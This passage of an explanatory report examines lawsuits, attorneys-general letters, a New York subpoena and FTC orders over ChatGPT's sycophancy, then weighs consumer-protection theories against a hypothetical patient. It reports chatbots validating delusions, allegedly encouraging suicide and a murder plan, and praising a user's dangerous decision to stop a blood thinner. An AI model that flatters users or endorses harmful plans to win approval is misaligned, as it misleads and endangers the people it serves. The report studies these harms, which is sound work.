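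Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions and directed them at her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said it would review the filing, and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. The videos do not show him discussing a plan to kill anyone, but the estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full history, so the public has seen only the parts he chose to post.

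More suits have followed. A June 2026 complaint, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, blames the chatbot's design for a daughter's death. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Bernard and Hendrix counted five private complaints in the same October week as the eight state suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

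In November, a suit covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleged that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to kill him, and that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety. The growing number of complaints shows that the allegations form a pattern, but it is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs, since publicity and specialized lawyers also lead to more suits.

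### From a flattering answer to an injury

Flattery harms someone only if they believe the answer, act on it, and suffer a loss that a better answer would probably have prevented. The experiments provide good evidence that people believe sycophantic answers, but less evidence that they act on them. Participants in the three-week trial reported stronger intentions to follow the sycophantic chatbot's advice, but a person who intends to invest in a restaurant loses no money unless they go through with it. None of the experiments showed that flattery led to a financial loss, a divorce or a psychiatric crisis.

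The trials were also unlikely to detect rare crises such as psychosis. If 1,000 people use a sycophantic chatbot in a trial and none has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 3.6 million people. Researchers also avoid exposing people in acute distress to a chatbot that might make them worse. Reassuring average results from healthy volunteers are therefore almost no evidence of how such a chatbot affects someone who is becoming psychotic.

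OpenAI argues that Adam Raine was already suicidal. An existing illness makes it harder to show that ChatGPT changed the outcome, because the person might have come to harm anyway, but it does not rule out harm from the chatbot. Agreement is riskier for someone with delusions than for most people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes emerging research suggesting that chatbots may worsen existing conditions by encouraging delusional thinking. It also calls the evidence limited, with small samples and few long-term studies. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, studied everyday conflicts and found that sycophancy affected people of many personalities and backgrounds.

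Transcripts can help establish whether ChatGPT caused harm, since they show what it wrote and how the person replied. But each side has reason to quote them selectively, and even a complete log omits what happened outside the conversation. The same history can contain a hundred referrals to a crisis line and one disastrous reply, in which case the order and timing of the messages matter more than the number of each kind.

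A fair assessment of harm must also consider the people ChatGPT helps. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5 percent of the user discussions it analyzed, including fears that constant validation leads people to cut off relationships. Other users valued the same warmth as a form of accessible therapy. Trial evidence for such benefits comes mainly from products designed to provide them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among students who had a well-being app than among those without one. This result does not show that an agreeable general-purpose chatbot would have the same effect.

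OpenAI may be able to supply the missing comparison from its own records, since it already runs A/B tests and has tools that detect signs of distress. Suppose 200,000 people received a more sycophantic version and 200,000 received an older one. At a rate of 0.15 percent, about 300 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and the two counts would seldom differ by more than about 50 by chance. If the count were 400 in the group with the more sycophantic version and 300 in the other, that would be strong evidence that the more sycophantic version was either worsening people's mental health or leading more of them to disclose their plans. Reading the conversations could help tell which.

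## How the attorneys general moved from warning letters to a subpoena

In August 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent AI companies a letter warning about chatbots that flirted with children. It did not mention sycophancy. A second letter, in December, centered on sycophancy, with a definition drawn partly from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. New York served the subpoena six months later.

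### The letters of August and September 2025

The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the first letter on August 25 to the chief executives of 13 companies, including OpenAI, on behalf of officials from 42 states and two territories. Reuters had just reported on internal Meta documents that let AI assistants "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The signers mostly criticized Meta and wrote only about harm to children.

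The attorneys general argued that companies that benefit from children's engagement have a legal obligation to those children as consumers. They also complained that companies treated broken families as an "irrelevant blip on engagement metrics", and warned that any company that knowingly harmed children would answer for it. In its press release, the National Association of Attorneys General called the letter a notification to the industry and acknowledged that it proposed no specific enforcement action.

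Eleven days later, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board alone. They had more leverage than most of their colleagues because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure its business. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two offices could review the plan because the company was registered in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. The letter followed a meeting with OpenAI's legal team that week, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Bonta and Jennings called the recent deaths of young chatbot users "unacceptable" and told the board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely (quoted in MLex, 2025).

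Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and said it was working on software to predict a user's age. Neither measure would do much about a chatbot that flatters adults. Bonta observed that the pending restructuring gave the company a reason besides safety to make changes.

### How the December letter defines sycophancy

On December 9, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies, this time addressing their legal representatives instead of their chief executives. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). Thirty-four of the offices had also signed the August letter. Ten of the August signers, including California, did not sign the December letter.

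Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out that a joint letter of this kind has no legal force. But the letter documents that the companies received a warning, which can matter in a later lawsuit over what a company knew.

The state attorneys general (2025) defined a model as sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They wrote that it may do so by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it, especially through flattery or agreement, or by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The last four behaviors match OpenAI's description of the withdrawn update in its post of May 2, 2025. OpenAI would find it hard to dispute its own wording, but the list describes one model's faults, so it is awkward as part of a general definition.

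The attorneys general define sycophancy more broadly than researchers do. Sharma and colleagues tested whether models gave in to a user's views at the expense of the truth, and Cheng and colleagues studied excessive protection of a user's self-image. Suppose a woman complains about her boss and a chatbot tells her to quit that night. The attorneys general would count this as sycophancy because the chatbot urged an impulsive action. Most researchers would first want to know whether she had already been leaning toward quitting.

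The definition is too narrow in one respect. Read literally, "single-mindedly" would exclude a model trained partly for approval and partly for accuracy or safety. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes such a model.

The signers defined a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including any in which the chatbot presents itself as human. A wrong train time would count, and "I'm so happy for you" might too. Researchers usually call invented facts hallucinations and reserve "delusion" for a person's fixed false belief. Under the wider definition, the states don't have to show that a user was ill or that the chatbot agreed with the user about anything. But the definition also makes some of their demands hard to meet, such as the demand that companies promptly notify users who saw potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. If just one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's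 1.2 billion weekly users saw such an output each week, OpenAI would have to send 1.2 million notices a week.

The letter contains little evidence about OpenAI in particular. Its list of harms includes the Connecticut killing and Adam Raine's suicide, but also two deaths linked to other companies' chatbots. One was the death of a New Jersey man whom a Meta chatbot had invited to New York. The other was the suicide of a 14-year-old, which led to a case against Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots. Of the letter's ten examples of disturbing conversations with children, eight cite a single advocacy group's report on Character Technologies' product. The material most specific to OpenAI is the company's own May post.

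### Its account of training and dark patterns

The state attorneys general used that post to explain the cause. Citing Sharma and colleagues, they wrote that RLHF is known to favor answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. Giving RLHF too much influence, for example by rewarding thumbs-up data, can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic. They added that "developers admit" this can raise safety concerns, though the only developer they cited was OpenAI.

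This is roughly right but simplifies both sources. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects, and OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the new signal from users' ratings, rather than RLHF as a whole.

In their first demand, the attorneys general asked each company to train everyone who provides RLHF on its policies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Such training could help with paid raters, but the signal OpenAI blamed came from ordinary ChatGPT users, who won't receive the training.

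The signers then made the legal argument that sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy". They gave anthropomorphization, harmful content and manipulating users to increase retention as examples, and cited DarkBench, the chatbot test described earlier, which lists sycophancy as a dark pattern. But its researchers chose that label for a benchmark, and a court would not have to adopt it.

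"Dark pattern" usually refers to a design, so the term also fits poorly with the claim that the developer did not intend the output. The letter partly resolves this by warning companies that they could also be liable for failing to fix harmful outputs after release. On that theory, a state would not need to prove that OpenAI set out to make a sycophantic model. It could argue that the company learned of the problem and did too little, so the May 2025 post is useful to the states for more than its account of how training works.

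Unlike the reported list of subpoena subjects, the letter connects sycophantic outputs to efforts to increase user retention. It offers no evidence that OpenAI accepted sycophancy to retain users.

### The demands and the subpoena

The letter ends with 16 demands. The second is that companies run "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests before offering a model to the public, to make sure it does not produce potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. OpenAI added such a test for sycophancy only after the April 2025 update. Another demand is that companies publish their safety results, including those on sycophancy, before a rollout. OpenAI had published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 that August.

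If a company cannot stop dangerous outputs, the signers want it to recall the product using procedures with a record of success. They cited a checklist from the federal agency that oversees consumer product recalls. A chatbot is in one sense easier to recall than a physical product, since OpenAI replaced the April update for everyone in about a day. But a company also needs a safe replacement, and the version OpenAI restored was reportedly sycophantic too.

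The attorneys general also asked for a clear, permanent warning about harmful outputs on the screen where people type. A warning may help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a reliable adviser. But in the *Science* experiments described earlier, labeling a reply as AI-written did not make it less influential.

The full text of the sixth demand is "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". The signers did not explain how far the separation should go. A rule keeping the sales department out of safety meetings would be easy to adopt, but it would not have prevented the April launch, when staff weighed A/B test results against colleagues' doubts. A stricter rule might forbid a company from using user return rates to justify overriding a safety objection. In the next, more concrete demand, the signers called on companies to name executives responsible for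 sycophantic and delusional outputs and for product releases, and to tie performance reviews to safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue".

Several demands resemble subjects on the Wall Street Journal's list, which Goddard quoted. The matches in this table are inferences, since the coalition has not said that it based the subpoena on the letter.

| Demand in the December letter | Reported subpoena subject it may match |
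|---|---|
| Policies on sycophantic outputs and tests before release | Model sycophancy; company policies |
| Recall of products with dangerous outputs | No clear match |
| Permanent on-screen warnings | No clear match |
| Policies against dark patterns | User engagement and retention; company policies |
| Separation of revenue from safety decisions | User engagement and retention; advertising |
| Named executives responsible for safety | Company policies |
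| Public reporting on training datasets | Deep learning models |
| Safeguards for children | Activities related to minors |

The Next Web describes the subpoena as seeking internal policies on safety testing before releases, which would closely match the letter. The Journal and Reuters lists do not include this detail. The subpoena also covers advertising and health data, which the letter does not discuss. The phrase "company policies" is too broad to be strong evidence of a connection, so the best evidence is the unusual word "sycophancy", which the August signers had not used.

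### From the January deadline to June

The signers asked each company to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, and to arrange meetings with their offices. They asked for replies by email to four staff members, so an answer from OpenAI would not automatically have become public. New York served the subpoena 21 weeks after the deadline. That timing could mean that OpenAI's reply was unsatisfactory, or that the lawyers had planned to investigate whatever OpenAI said and needed the spring to organize.

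Harvey wrote that the "same 42-state coalition" was behind both documents. The number is poor evidence for that, since the December signers included the District of Columbia and three territories, while the August letter had signers from exactly 42 states. The leadership also seems to have changed. In June, ABA Journal named New York and Colorado as the two leading states, and neither was among the four that led the December letter. Both had signed the August and December letters, though, so at least part of the group carried over.

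### What New York can compel

A company can ignore a warning letter at some risk to its reputation, but ignoring a subpoena can lead to a court order. James's office has not named the statute it used, but section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law is likely. It allows the attorney general to investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business and to issue subpoenas before suing. Section 349 of the state's General Business Law provides a similar power over deceptive practices.

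Such a subpoena lets the office demand documents and data, including internal messages, and question people under oath. The office generally cannot make a company run a new experiment, so OpenAI's files will contain the ideal comparison of versions described earlier only if the company made it. The office normally cannot obtain lawyers' confidential advice either.

If OpenAI wants to challenge the subpoena as too broad, New York's procedural rules require it to first ask the attorney general's office to withdraw or modify it. OpenAI can then go to the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. Winning there is hard because New York's highest court held in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988) that a judge should cancel an attorney general's subpoena only if it obviously cannot uncover anything legitimate, or if the information is utterly irrelevant to a proper inquiry.

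OpenAI would therefore struggle to keep sycophancy out of the investigation altogether. It has a better chance of limiting what it must hand over, for example to messages from the employees who trained and launched GPT-4o, or to documents from 2024 onward. If the two sides cannot agree, James's office can ask a judge to order compliance, and OpenAI could be held in contempt if it defied that order.

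Documents a company turns over are only partly confidential. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as law enforcement records whose release would interfere with an investigation. The case for withholding law enforcement records weakens once the investigation ends. Offices in a multistate case usually agree on confidentiality terms before they share a company's documents, since each state has its own public-records law. If a state sues, it may quote internal messages in its complaint, often after a dispute over redactions.

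Not every state requires a subpoena to stay secret. When Alabama opened its investigation of the Hugging Face hacking in August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) published its subpoena in full. That subpoena relied on Alabama law, so we can't infer from its text what New York's subpoena says.

### The Federal Trade Commission got there first

Harvey called the June investigation the first major one to focus on how a chatbot behaves. Nine months earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, had also forced a company to hand over information about how its chatbot behaved.

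In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required each company to answer 23 sets of questions in a sworn report within 45 days.

The inquiry concerned AI companions, especially their effects on children and teenagers. The FTC defined a companion widely enough to take in ChatGPT, as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support or professional advice. Among other things, it demanded:

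- plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and the features that had done so or were likely to
- monthly counts of daily users, and figures on how long typical and heavy users spent chatting
- research on anything that affected engagement or caused harm, including A/B tests
- the tests and thresholds used before each major release, and the job title of whoever approved it
- documents about concerns that employees had raised over negative effects

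The FTC did not use the word "sycophancy" in its questions or definitions, but it defined a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect of using a chatbot or of its outputs, which covers harmful flattery. It also counted Slack messages as documents and set January 2022 as the usual starting date. A full answer from OpenAI should therefore have included the Slack discussion in which, according to the Times, staff raised the sycophancy of the April 2025 update, unless the company had a legal reason to withhold it.

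In some ways the FTC's demand was stronger than an ordinary subpoena for documents, because companies had to write explanations and compile statistics, including the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily chatting time. Percentiles are more useful here than an average, which could hide heavy use by a small share of users. For example, if the median user chats for 5 minutes a day and the 95th percentile is 3 hours, one user in 20 chats for at least 3 hours a day.

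The order also shows how lawyers narrow such demands. The FTC encouraged companies to propose a smaller search and required them to say within 14 days whether they held all the information requested. It promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and generally to give a company 10 days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. It also told companies not to hand over user communications protected by federal privacy law unless the order specifically requested them. New York may face similar limits if it wants ChatGPT conversations as well as OpenAI's internal records.

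Before the June subpoena, Florida had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University, and prosecutors had reviewed the suspect's chats, according to The Next Web.

The June subpoena may still be the earliest publicly reported demand in which officials who could sue OpenAI listed sycophancy by name. Because the subpoena overlaps with the FTC's questions, OpenAI should already have collected many of the usage figures and test results that New York is likely to want, which weakens any argument that finding them would be too much work.

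### What has happened since June 2026

Public reporting up to early December does not appear to mention a settlement or a court fight over the subpoena. That fits both the cooperation OpenAI described in June and months of bargaining over search terms, since neither normally leaves a public record until someone goes to court.

States have meanwhile pressed OpenAI on other subjects. In an August 3 letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records on the Hugging Face intrusion. Eleven of them had also signed the December letter. The group did not mention the June subpoena in the August letter.

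The next official description of the investigation may appear in the prospectus for OpenAI's share offering. The Next Web and Harvey both wrote that OpenAI would have to disclose the investigation there. They are probably right, though federal rules leave companies some judgment about which legal matters are important enough to include. In May, before the subpoena, ten attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings carefully because they were concerned about Altman's personal investments, according to Bloomberg's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

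OpenAI must publish its confidential filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the delayed offering to investors. The prospectus could then identify the states involved or the laws they are relying on.

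## How consumer-protection law could apply to sycophancy and engagement

To sue OpenAI under New York's consumer-protection statute, the attorney general would have to show that the company did something deceptive, unfair or abusive. The statute does not mention chatbots or sycophancy, and courts have mostly applied these general terms to sellers, lenders and advertisers. Some states also ban unconscionable conduct, and the common law can make a company liable for failing to warn people about a dangerous product. Each theory requires different proof, so the relevant OpenAI records also differ.

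An invented case helps compare them. Ruth, a 61-year-old in Albany, takes a blood thinner because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. In May 2026, she tells ChatGPT that she feels fine, hates the bruises the pills cause and plans to stop taking them. She asks it to confirm that this is sensible. ChatGPT praises her for listening to her body and does not mention strokes. She stops taking the pills and has a stroke three weeks later.

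### What New York added in 2026

Until February 2026, section 349 of New York's General Business Law banned only deceptive acts and practices, which made it one of the country's narrower consumer-protection laws, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026). James proposed the FAIR Business Practices Act to broaden it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. It extended the ban to unfair and abusive acts when it took effect on February 17, 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the added bans, so Ruth could still sue under section 349 only for deception.

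Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to narrow it. The amendment, which she signed on March 27, preserves earlier court decisions that limit the statute to "consumer-oriented" conduct, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026). Roughly, the conduct must affect consumers at large, not just the parties to a private dispute. That should be easy to show for a product OpenAI offers to the general public.

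The amendment also removed a statement of purpose that would have helped in a case about AI. The original bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), described the new definitions as expansive and said the state must anticipate abuses involving "new and emerging technologies". In her approval memorandum, Hochul instead called for reading "unfair" and "abusive" consistently with federal law.

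New York's ban on unfair and abusive acts took effect on February 17, 2026, four days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The law has no clause that applies it to earlier conduct, and New York courts generally presume that new liability covers only later conduct. James could therefore challenge the April 2025 update as deceptive, but probably not as unfair or abusive under section 349. Most other states already banned unfair practices in 2025, so other coalition members could have an unfairness claim over that update that New York lacks.

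The act lets the attorney general sue an out-of-state company that does business in New York, so OpenAI's location is not much of an obstacle. Before suing, she must normally notify the company and give it ten calendar days to explain why she should not.

### Deception

Under the FTC's 1983 test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. New York's courts use a very similar test. The state does not have to prove that a specific consumer was harmed, as theinnovationattorney points out.

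If OpenAI had advertised that ChatGPT gives "straight answers about your health, even unwelcome ones" while its own tests showed that the model endorsed one in five dangerous medical plans, the advertisement would be misleading even if Ruth never saw it. It would very likely also be material, because the FTC normally presumes that express claims and claims about health affect people's choices.

OpenAI's statements are more guarded. Its Model Spec discourages sycophancy but doesn't promise that the model will always avoid it. The company's January 2026 statement, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," is riskier because it is a factual claim about how the company works. OpenAI's launch criteria, staff targets and reward signals could show whether that claim is true. The statement doesn't cover how often people return, though.

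Many promises about AI are too vague to support a deception case. For example, OpenAI says it is "working hard" to make its systems more useful and reliable, which *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) calls an aspiration. TechFreedom, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, submitted the comments to the FTC. Their best comparison is with Fox News's former slogan, "Fair and Balanced". In 2004, the FTC's chairman declined to act on a complaint about it because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. A case built on the word "helpful" would have the same problem, but a case built on a false statement about what OpenAI measures would not.

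A state could also argue that OpenAI failed to tell users that ChatGPT's training can favor answers they like, which people who use it for information may not expect. OpenAI explained this in a May 2025 blog post, but many users probably never read it.

The FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy, published in July 2026, supports the omission argument. The FTC mainly wants to stop companies from building hidden political aims into their models, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes broader reasoning. Companies market AI as a source of accurate and useful answers, so a company that deliberately steers its system toward a different, undisclosed objective may be deceiving its customers. Winning users' approval could be such an objective. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes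 that this reasoning extends the law of deception from what a company says about its product to how it designs and optimizes a model.

OpenAI would reply that it did not intend the sycophancy of April 2025. The FTC's draft treats errors that come from technical limits, such as invented facts, more leniently than deliberate steering. Sycophancy would fit the description of deliberate steering if OpenAI's staff knew that giving thumbs-up data more weight made the model agree too much, and kept that weight because it improved retention. It would look more like a technical limit if they tried to remove the flattery and failed.

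The company could also point to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. Under the FTC's draft, a disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect. ChatGPT's notice is easy to see, but Ruth would learn from it only that an answer might be wrong, not that telling ChatGPT what she hoped to hear might lead it to give her that answer even if it's wrong. A disclaimer also does not excuse a false promise. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that under the draft a company could deceive people by claiming that its system makes fewer mistakes than it does.

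### Unfairness

New York law treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The current definition follows federal law. Most other states use a similar one, according to *Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Skadden.

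A stroke is clearly a substantial injury. Under FTC guidance from 1980, emotional distress alone ordinarily doesn't qualify as one, but a small harm to many people can. A state could therefore bring an unfairness claim more easily over bad medical or financial advice than over a chatbot that leaves people somewhat lonelier or more self-righteous.

Causation is harder to prove. OpenAI would point out that Ruth had decided to stop taking the pills before she asked. The experiments on sycophancy mostly measured beliefs and intentions, and none followed people to an injury like hers. The words "likely to cause" help the state somewhat, because they let it prove a risk across many users without proving what would have happened to Ruth.

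Suppose 10,000 New Yorkers a month each tell ChatGPT about a dangerous medical plan. One version of ChatGPT endorses 5 percent of these plans, and a more candid version endorses 1 percent, so the first gives 400 more endorsements. If one in 20 people who receive these additional endorsements follows the plan but would otherwise have held back, 20 more people a month would follow a dangerous plan. OpenAI's tests could supply the two endorsement rates. The one-in-20 figure would be harder to establish, and the company's lawyers would attack it.

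Ruth could have avoided the injury by calling her doctor. But people can protect themselves only from harm they have reason to expect, and ChatGPT's praise gave her no sign that anything was wrong. The argument would be weaker if she had ignored advice from ChatGPT to check with her doctor, or if she had deliberately chosen a flattering personality from a menu that explained the risk.

OpenAI's best argument on benefits is that people like agreeable answers. In one trial, slightly over half of participants wanted to keep using the sycophantic chatbot when they could compare it with others. A pleasant manner has value, particularly for someone who finds a blunt adviser hard to talk to. The state would reply that Ruth liked her answer too, because she did not know what it left out.

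The size of the benefits weighed against the harm depends largely on how the court defines the practice. If the practice is ChatGPT's friendly manner as a whole, the benefits are enormous. If it is the release of a version that endorsed dangerous plans when OpenAI had a corrected version ready, the only relevant benefit is whatever users would have lost by getting the corrected version. If an A/B test showed that users were almost as satisfied with the corrected version, OpenAI could claim little benefit.

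### Abusive and unconscionable conduct

Under the amended statute, which appears in New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), a practice can be abusive in either of two ways. It can materially interfere with a person's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. Or it can take unreasonable advantage of one of the following:

- a person's lack of understanding of a product's material risks, costs or conditions
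- a person's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using a product
- a person's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

Reliance fits Ruth's case best, since she treated ChatGPT as an adviser. OpenAI would say that it is not her doctor and never promised to act as one. Marketing that presented ChatGPT as a trusted source of medical help would weaken that defense, as would research showing that OpenAI knew many users relied on it this way. The company had already acknowledged in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

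The state would also have to show that OpenAI took unreasonable advantage of Ruth's reliance, not just that it harmed her through carelessness. If OpenAI found in experiments that users like her came back more often when ChatGPT praised them, and managers chose the more flattering version for that reason, the state could argue that the company profited from their trust.

The definition doesn't require proof of injury or a weighing of benefits, which makes it attractive to an attorney general, but it is also less familiar. Lent and colleagues say only a handful of states ban abusive practices, and they expect New York's courts to look for guidance especially to decisions from California and Nevada. Congress used nearly the same definition for consumer finance in 2010, so much of the experience in applying it involves loans and other financial products. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot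 a question is in a different position from a borrower who relies on a loan servicer, and a court could reasonably hesitate to treat them alike.

In the December 2025 letter, the state attorneys general also mentioned unconscionable practices, which states define differently. Texas law, for example, covers conduct that takes advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". Ruth lacked knowledge about her medicine that ChatGPT could have given her, but one bad answer might not be grossly unfair. The claim would be stronger if OpenAI had known that flattery was especially dangerous for people with delusions and had still encouraged them to rely on the chatbot.

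### Failure to warn

A failure-to-warn claim normally requires proof that a company knew or should have known about a product's danger, did not give an adequate warning, and caused an injury as a result. The injured person usually brings such a claim, but an attorney general can often use the same facts in a deception case by arguing that the missing warning was a material omission.

Ruth could easily show that OpenAI knew about the general risk, because the company described it publicly in May 2025. Medical test results and user complaints could show whether it knew specifically that the 2026 version would endorse stopping a blood thinner. She would also have to show that she would have noticed the warning and kept taking her pills. A general notice saying "ChatGPT may agree with you too readily" might not have changed her mind. A stroke warning in the answer itself would probably have been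 more likely to, but adding one would change the answer as well as warn about the product.

How far product liability applies to chatbots is not settled. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbots sue developers. Plaintiffs have already filed suits without waiting for Congress to act.

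### The records that could decide each element

A document can help either side, depending on when it was written and who read it. A test showing high sycophancy is much stronger evidence against OpenAI if managers saw the results before the launch.

| What the state must show | Records that would help the state | Records that would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A claim was misleading | Test results that contradict an advertisement or public promise | Tests that supported the claim when OpenAI made it |
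| The claim was material | Research showing that people chose ChatGPT because they expected honest advice | Research showing that few people noticed or cared about the claim |
| Substantial injury was likely | Logs and complaints about people acting on dangerous answers | Comparisons showing no more harm than with a candid version |
| Users could not reasonably avoid it | Studies showing that users could not recognize flattery | Prominent warnings that changed what users did |
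| Benefits did not outweigh it | Tests of a less sycophantic version that worked equally well | Evidence that corrections made answers less accurate or useful |
| OpenAI took unreasonable advantage of users | Launch memos that favored flattery because it increased retention | Decisions to reject a popular version because it flattered people |
| OpenAI knew of the danger | Staff warnings before launch and records of the weight on thumbs-up data | Evidence that it tested for the danger and found none |

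Reward weights alone would seldom be conclusive, because their effect depends on the other signals. The state would also need tests of the model trained with those weights.

### Penalties and how to count violations

New York's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). Lent and colleagues describe a higher penalty for willful violations, of up to $15,000 each or three times the restitution due. But under the statute, that penalty applies only to violations during an "abnormal disruption of the market", such as a natural disaster that leads the governor to declare an emergency, so it would not normally apply to a chatbot.

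Suppose a court finds that OpenAI unlawfully released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people about dangerous medical plans, and that 1,000 New Yorkers each received four such replies. The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The decision to release the version | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each affected user | 1,000 | $5 million |
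| Each sycophantic reply | 4,000 | $20 million |

The penalty section does not define a violation, so a court in a deception case might count each false advertisement, each time it appeared, or each person who saw it. California's courts had to decide how to count violations when the state sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge counted about 275,000, many of them individual brochures and other communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million in total. In 2022, an appeals court cut the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what company representatives said in many of the conversations the judge had counted. New York's courts don't have to follow that approach, but the case shows how modest penalties can add up and why the state needs evidence about individual communications.

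New York law adds a penalty for consumer fraud against elderly people, which could matter because the subpoena reportedly covers older users. James can also seek restitution and a court order to stop the conduct. Restitution may be small for people who used ChatGPT for free, since they have no subscription fee to recover.

If penalties were counted by reply, the court would have to decide which replies were sycophantic. Experts disagree about whether softened criticism and a deferential tone qualify, and a $5,000 penalty for each use of a phrase like "Great question!" would be unreasonable. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the FTC's draft misunderstands what "accurate" means for AI systems.

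The vagueness of "sycophancy" is a weaker objection to liability than to penalties and court orders. The state can prove that an advertisement was false, or that a reply endorsed a dangerous plan, without using the word. But an order telling OpenAI to "stop being sycophantic" could be too vague to enforce. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order in the *LabMD* case because it required reasonable data security without saying clearly what the company had to do. A better order would require OpenAI to run specified tests before each release and publish the results.

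### Free speech and the Garcia ruling

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech but gives advertising less protection than most other speech. Szóka and colleagues argue that when ChatGPT answers a question, its developer is speaking, usually in a way unrelated to advertising. They add that the FTC has never policed encyclopedias or other non-commercial speech for accuracy. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression.

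The argument is strongest where a state objects to the answer itself. Ruth was harmed by words about her medicine, and Szóka and colleagues cite *FTC v. Agora Financial* to show how a court might respond. Agora sold a book with a supposed method for treating diabetes. The court declined to apply the usual standard for medical products to the book's contents, but found two actionable misrepresentations in the advertising. If a court treated ChatGPT like that book, a state could more easily challenge what OpenAI promised about ChatGPT's answers than the medical advice in them.

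ChatGPT differs from a book because it wrote its reply for one person who had described her own condition. States could also target OpenAI's conduct, such as how it trained and tested the model. But training a model involves choices about what it will say, so a court might not treat design as fully separate from speech.

The best-known ruling on chatbots and free speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of the 14-year-old Florida boy mentioned in the December letter sued the company behind his companion chatbot for wrongful death and product liability, among other claims. The defendants compared the company's chatbot characters to those in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

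On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Akin's title overstates how final the ruling was. Conway also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

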